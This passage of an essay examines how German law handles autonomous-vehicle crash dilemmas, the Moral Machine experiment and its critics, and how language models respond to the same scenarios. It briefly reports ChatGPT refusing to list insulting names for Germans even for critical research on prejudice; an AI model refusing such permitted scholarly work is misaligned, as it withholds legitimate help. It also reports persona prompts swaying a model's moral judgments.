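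Predictions of injury are harder to classify. Von Ungern-Sternberg accepted the use of age to predict harm, but she wrote before the Act existed. Such calculations are difficult to defend under clause (c), because they weight people by a personal characteristic, whatever the purpose.

The Act leaves open whether a car may hit one person to spare five. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so clause (c) doesn't forbid counting people. A manufacturer could argue that clause (a) even favours counting, since five deaths are more harm than one. The constitutional ban on offsetting lives weighs against that argument. The duty to obey traffic law also weighs against swerving onto a pavement, where cars may not drive, but it doesn't settle the case if the one person is in the next lane.

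In Simanowski's example of a child and a group of pensioners, the Act rules out considering their ages but leaves the manufacturer to consider how many people are on each side.

### Whether lawmakers should have gone further

One legal criticism of the Act is that a state may not leave the question of numbers open. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to take reasonable precautions against known deadly risks, which is why they must have traffic rules such as alcohol limits. If parliament writes no rule, carmakers decide between lives without the authority to do so. They also have little reason to discuss the matter openly, because doing so doesn't sell cars. A driver can use some judgement in applying a general duty to reduce harm, but an engineer must turn that duty into numbers, and different numbers put different people at risk.

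Critics who take this view lean towards protecting the larger group. They argue that the aircraft judgment is a poor guide because a car rarely chooses between certain deaths and instead compares chances of avoiding harm. They also cite the siege of the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow, where the authorities released gas that affected both the terrorists and their hostages. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not violate the right to life, and the decisive factor was the hostages' real chance of survival. But the gas was also part of an attempt to rescue the hostages, as these critics concede, whereas swerving does not help the pedestrian on the pavement. The argument from uncertainty is also weak when the smaller group's death is almost certain, because little uncertainty then distinguishes the car from the aircraft, yet its defenders would consider protecting the larger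 group even in that case.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the question open. The Federal Constitutional Court might well strike down a statute that ordered cars to swerve, as it did the law on hijacked aircraft. If the statute instead ordered cars to stay in lane, every manufacturer would have to let five people die even when swerving would kill only one. In 2020 a European Commission expert group also declined to prescribe a solution. It noted that switching a car from ordinary risk reduction to a special programme for dilemmas might be difficult, and it wanted the public to help work out the answers.

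German law can also compensate victims without deciding whether the car's decision was right. The vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault, and victims can claim directly from the insurer, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service. For automated driving, lawmakers doubled the liability limit for personal injury to 10 million euros. These rules help injured people and bereaved families, but they apply only after the accident, so they don't affect whom the car hits.

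The critics are right that manufacturers decide what the statute leaves open, but that doesn't mean parliament must choose between one person and five. It could require manufacturers to disclose what their cars do in such cases, which would at least let regulators and the public object.

### What a manufacturer must declare

The Act contains no such duty. Under sections 1e and 1f, a manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment, describe the system and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e(2). With this declaration, the manufacturer confirms that its car does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The licensing authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), then grants the operating permit if the technical conditions are met. Neither section requires the manufacturer to state what the car does when it must endanger either one person or five.

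Even the promise not to distinguish between people by characteristics such as age may be hard to keep if the car learns from data. A driving model trained on human traffic could react differently to children and adults in an emergency, even if nobody intended it. The manufacturer would have to test for this, because the difference would not appear in any written rule.

The European route to approval is similar. The EU regulation of 2022 forbids weighting by personal characteristics and, like the Mercedes rule, forbids ranking people outside the car below its occupants. It also calls for the car's strategy to take the vulnerability of road users into account. It requires cars to minimise risks but doesn't specify whether that means hitting the smaller group.

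After a crash, the data stored under the Act would not necessarily reveal the car's priorities. Section 1g requires the keeper to store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, including speed, acceleration and software version. The list has no separate entry for people the car detected, so an investigator could establish that the car swerved and still not know whether it had counted the people around it.

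The permit procedure has had little practical effect so far. The federal government proposed the Act in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular service. A little over five years later, on 27 April 2026, the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. The KBA had approved two Level 3 systems, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but these need a driver who can take over. Both companies announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them.

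The services that carry passengers are trials, for which the Act provides a separate test permit. In July 2026 the Volkswagen subsidiary Moia was offering free rides in Hamburg with safety operators on board (Popa, 2026, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*). By early December more than 1,000 people there could book its vans. Moia and the city's transport company Hochbahn were each using ten vehicles, still with safety drivers (Radio Hamburg, *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*). Uber and the Chinese company Momenta were running a trial in Munich with a safety person in the car (Schwarzwälder Bote, *Autonomes Fahren in München*).

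Waymo announced in September that it would begin test drives in Munich and hoped to open a commercial service towards the end of 2027 (Kizilirmak, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, 2026). It was probably also preparing to start in Berlin (ntv, *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin*, 2026). A commercial service needs vehicle approval, vehicle registration, an approved operating area and a passenger-transport licence.

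### Whether society had to decide

The Act counts against Simanowski's claim if "society" means the legislature. Parliament knew about the problem, had the Commission's rules and legalised driverless cars without deciding whether a car should spare one person or five. The United States had legislated even less as of 2023, with no federal or state rule on such dilemmas, although robotaxis were already on the road. Kizilirmak puts the commercial fleet in countries such as the United States and China at more than 8,000 vehicles in over 20 cities.

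A narrower version of his claim holds. German lawmakers felt obliged to exclude age as a criterion and to stop manufacturers from favouring their own customers, and these are moral rules written before any accident. Where lawmakers wrote no rule, the outcome depends on what the manufacturer chose or failed to choose. Parliament could leave those cases undecided because the Act lets the manufacturer decide them without having to tell anyone what it chose.

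## The Moral Machine and moral rules by majority

German law leaves manufacturers to decide whether a car may spare the larger of two groups. They could ask the public, as a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has done, on a scale that no carmaker is likely to match. In June 2016 the team opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge imaginary accidents. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

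### How the experiment worked

Each visitor saw two possible outcomes of an accident and clicked on the one they found preferable. In one case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors knew for certain who would die, a certainty the researchers admit is technologically unrealistic.

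A session consisted of 13 accidents, one of them generated entirely at random. The other 12 tested six attributes, with two accidents for each: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Each accident involved two groups of one to five members, drawn from a cast of 20 characters that included a baby, doctors, a criminal and a homeless person. The software also varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These three variations brought the total to nine attributes and about 26 million possible accidents.

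Because the software mixed the attributes at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. Their measure is the average marginal component effect. For age it is

effect = P(young spared) − P(old spared),

averaged over all the other attributes. The result was 0.49, meaning that the young had a chance of survival 49 percentage points higher than the old. Since one group lived and the other died, the young survived in about three quarters of these decisions and the old in about one quarter.

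The figure is not the share of people who favour the young. It would be about 0.5 if everybody spared the young three times out of four, or if half the respondents always spared the young and the other half ignored age.

### What people preferred, and where

Respondents most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people who crossed legally, people of higher status, the fit and women, but less strongly. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course.

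The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Its respondents had especially strong preferences for sparing the young, women and the fit, but a weaker preference than elsewhere for sparing humans over pets.

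Many of these differences are matters of degree. Japan had the weakest preference of the 130 countries for saving the larger group, but *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) still reports an effect of 0.374 there, which means Japanese respondents spared the larger group in roughly 69 of 100 decisions.

Awad and colleagues compared their results with the German Ethics Commission's rules. The public agrees with the Commission that people come before animals, and it strongly supports saving the greater number, which the Commission left open. But the public's preference for saving the young conflicts with the Commission's ban on distinguishing people by personal features. The researchers warn that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, but they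 do not conclude that Germany should defer to the public.

### Cars that people praise and would not buy

Three members of the team, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, had already found a different problem with public opinion. Their paper *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) reports six online surveys of Americans from 2015. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, approval fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

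The third survey asked people to imagine riding with a family member and to rate how likely they were to buy an autonomous car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for one that always protected its passengers. Participants wanted other people to use the car that minimised deaths.

A law requiring cars to minimise deaths could remove the choice, but most participants disliked that too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the law might increase deaths overall if it led people to keep driving themselves for longer.

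These were guesses about a product that nobody could yet buy. With robotaxis, passengers buy a ride and have no say in the software, so the operator is now the one tempted to protect the customer.

### Whether the question produced the answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that age or gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose whom a car should kill, as in the original experiment, and gave much the same answers as the original participants. The other group could also choose to treat both sides equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7 per cent of the first group saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of the second group chose equal treatment.

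Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean anyone wanted racist cars on the road.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording because the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. An equally accurate description of the third, as killing children and old people indiscriminately, would sound much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

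The reply also argues that people who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. But the effect disappears only if nearly everyone ignores age, and a figure of 0.49 is compatible with half of the participants ignoring it.

Their unpublished data are better evidence. After a session, users could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common position for gender and fitness but not for age. Preferences clearly reversed only for social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but chose equality on the slider. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result, although the pattern was similar among users who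 had moved that slider.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat them equally" rules out certain reasons for choosing a path but does not determine which path a car should take. So they gave 102 participants a third option that named a specific rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between victims. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the impartial option in each study.

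| Feature to ignore | Bigman and Gray, "treat equally" | Bigman and Gray, neutral wording | Paulo and colleagues, a named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9 | 92.6 | 89.5 |
| Age | 77.3 | 61.1 | 41.2 |

Support for ignoring gender hardly depends on the wording. Support for ignoring age falls as the option becomes more concrete, and in the newest study 58.8 per cent of participants would save the child. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the clash with German law is not merely a product of the website's design.

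Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules. Participants chose it 76 per cent of the time when it was on offer, compared with 67 per cent for chance and 61 per cent for alternation. Wörner defends a similar rule on legal grounds. However, each accident had one possible victim on either side, so the study did not test whether people would still want the car to stay in lane if that killed five.

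### From preferences to rules

About 2.3 million volunteers took part in the Moral Machine, making 17 decisions each on average. Its global averages count decisions, so people who played more had more influence. A country with 101 respondents barely affects the totals, while the largest national sample had 448,125. Awad and colleagues concede that the sample is self-selected and that policymakers should not treat it as definitive evidence of what societies want.

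In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, Armin Grunwald, a member of the Ethics Commission, accuses the researchers of a beginner's mistake, the naturalistic fallacy, which is to infer what ought to be from what is. This objection would apply even if the sample were perfect. He says the same method would almost certainly bring back the death penalty if people were polled after every serious crime.

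The international lawyer Silja Vöneky adds that intuitions absorb a society's prejudices, so people must test them against ethical principles rather than derive the principles from them. One of the experiment's findings supports her. The more unequal a country's incomes, the more strongly its respondents preferred to save people of high status. Cars that followed local opinion would then protect the poor least in the countries where they were already worst off.

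The researchers accept much of this. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) write that policy experts should settle such trade-offs, rather than a referendum. Experts need to know public preferences so that they can accommodate them or prepare to justify a different rule, and they may use those preferences to break a tie. The 2018 article is less cautious in its closing pages, where the researchers hope that a community will decide what is right and make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

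Using public opinion as a tie-breaker is worth taking seriously in Germany, because the Ethics Commission could not agree on how to treat the number of victims and the public has a clear view. But a tie-breaker can only choose among lawful options, so public opinion has a role here only if von Ungern-Sternberg is right that a car may lawfully count victims, which Wörner disputes.

The Moral Machine responses also don't settle the choices that engineers face more often. Awad and colleagues imagine that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One driving program would reduce this to 15 passengers and five cyclists, another to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs would kill 20 people, so the preference for saving more lives doesn't help choose between them. The researchers describe their data as only a starting point for studying such cases.

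### Language models take the same test

Researchers now use the Moral Machine to examine language models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 scenarios to each of 75 model configurations. He calculated the nine effects for each one and measured the distance *D* between them and the human averages. The distance shrank slowly with the number of parameters *S*:

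D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in model size reduces the distance by about 21 per cent (a factor of 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79). Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially the smaller models.

Takemoto describes this as better alignment and more reliable moral judgment, which is questionable because the human averages include preferences for the young, for women and for people of high status. A model that matched people on everything else but ignored age, as German law requires of a car, would still be at a distance of 0.49, so its compliance with the law would count as an error.

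Some models' answers are also easy to change. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) began each prompt with a short description of who the model was supposed to be. GPT-4o tended to favour people of high status when told it was a conservative person, and people of low status when told it was progressive. Political views made little difference among human respondents. The three models in the study are old by now, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's answer to one prompt as its fixed moral view.

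### Simanowski on counting hands

Simanowski objects to moral rules by majority in a 2023 essay in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik. His objection concerns chatbots, and the essay does not mention the Moral Machine. He criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

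OpenAI has presented this as a way of sharing out decisions about a model's values. Simanowski replies that people rate without arguing, as in an election, so the majority wins rather than the better argument. He suggests that the real message of AI may be the "mathematisation" of ethics as well as of morality. In the usual German distinction, morality is what people hold to be right, and ethics is the reasoned examination of it. Counting is a reasonable way to find out what people hold to be right, but Simanowski worries that it replaces ethics.

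The objection needs some refinement, because democracies also decide by majority vote. But people argue in public before an election, and a constitutional court can later strike down what the majority decides. The ratings lack both public debate and court review. Developers could at least collect reasons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) required participants, who compared examples involving self-driving cars, to explain each preference. In standard RLHF, however, the model is trained only on the preferences.

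Simanowski also overstates the role of the majority. He reports that ChatGPT refused to list insulting names for Germans, even for critical work on national prejudice, because it was meant to encourage respectful communication. That looks much more like a company's rule than the result of a vote.

His objection is partly right about the Moral Machine. Visitors clicked without giving reasons, and the researchers turned the clicks into numbers. But the researchers do not want those numbers to replace deliberation about policy. Takemoto's scale is a better example of what Simanowski fears, because it measures good judgment by closeness to the average.

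His alternative is harder to identify. He notes in Blätter that it is unclear whether people should find an AI's values by reason or by observation, and he thinks agreement is unlikely even within one country. The Ethics Commission weighed the arguments and still did not agree.

Simanowski develops the idea in *Sprachmaschinen* (2025), a book on the philosophy of language models. Its chapter on values has a section called "Mathematische Ethik", according to the contents list on Schweitzer Online. Filk (2026) reports in *Die Sprachmaschine als kulturstiftendes Medium* that the book extends the argument from values to truth. Simanowski argues there that language models replace what is true with what is probable, so that whatever most people think about the world counts as true. The claim suits questions of value better than mathematics or programming, where developers can reward a model for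 answers that a computer has checked.

Filk admires the book but complains that it hardly distinguishes between models and training methods. The complaint matters here because a majority of texts, a majority of raters and a company's own rules may each lead to a different answer.

### Cars and chatbots

Simanowski treats the chatbot as a second case of the car's dilemma, because automation makes people decide in advance what they used to decide as situations arose. But the two cases differ in what a person can do about the result.

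Someone who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot can object, rephrase the question or try another model. The chatbot can also present both sides of a dispute or decline to answer. Models often declined when researchers first gave them car dilemmas for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025). But a car that cannot stop has to take some path, and the person it kills has no chance to contest the choice.

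Simanowski's remedy relies on this difference. He wants pupils to ask several models the same question, for instance about abortion or assisted dying, and work out why the answers differ, which a pedestrian can't do with autonomous vehicles.

His best reply is that people contest only what they notice. He cites GPT-3's summary of an Australian proposal for stricter gun laws, which included a warning about losing the right to self-defence, contrary to the spirit of the proposal. The model had learned mainly from American texts, and a reader who did not know this might have taken the warning as neutral. He was to speak about such gradual damage in November 2026, according to Friedrich-Schiller-Universität Jena's *Abendvortrag "Der neue Teufelspakt mit der KI und seine Allmählichkeitsschäden"*. A fatal crash attracts investigators, and the manufacturer can change the software in every other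 car, but a slight bias in millions of answers may last for years because no single answer does enough harm to cause alarm. Still, researchers caught the American slant by comparing the summary with the proposal, and any reader could have done the same.

Chatbots and autonomous vehicles also differ in who is harmed by a user's choice of values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested letting each society, or even each user, choose the values of its AI. Simanowski calls this the ultimate filter bubble. With a chatbot, much of the harm falls on the user who made the choice. If car owners chose their cars' values, the harm would fall on pedestrians, and the surveys of 2015 suggest that many owners would choose to protect themselves.

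The difference between answers and collisions is smaller when a language model controls a machine. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* already uses the Moral Machine's national figures to test robots controlled by such models. If a line about politics in the instructions can change whom a model would save, that line could also change what a robot does, and nobody would have a chance to object before the robot acted.
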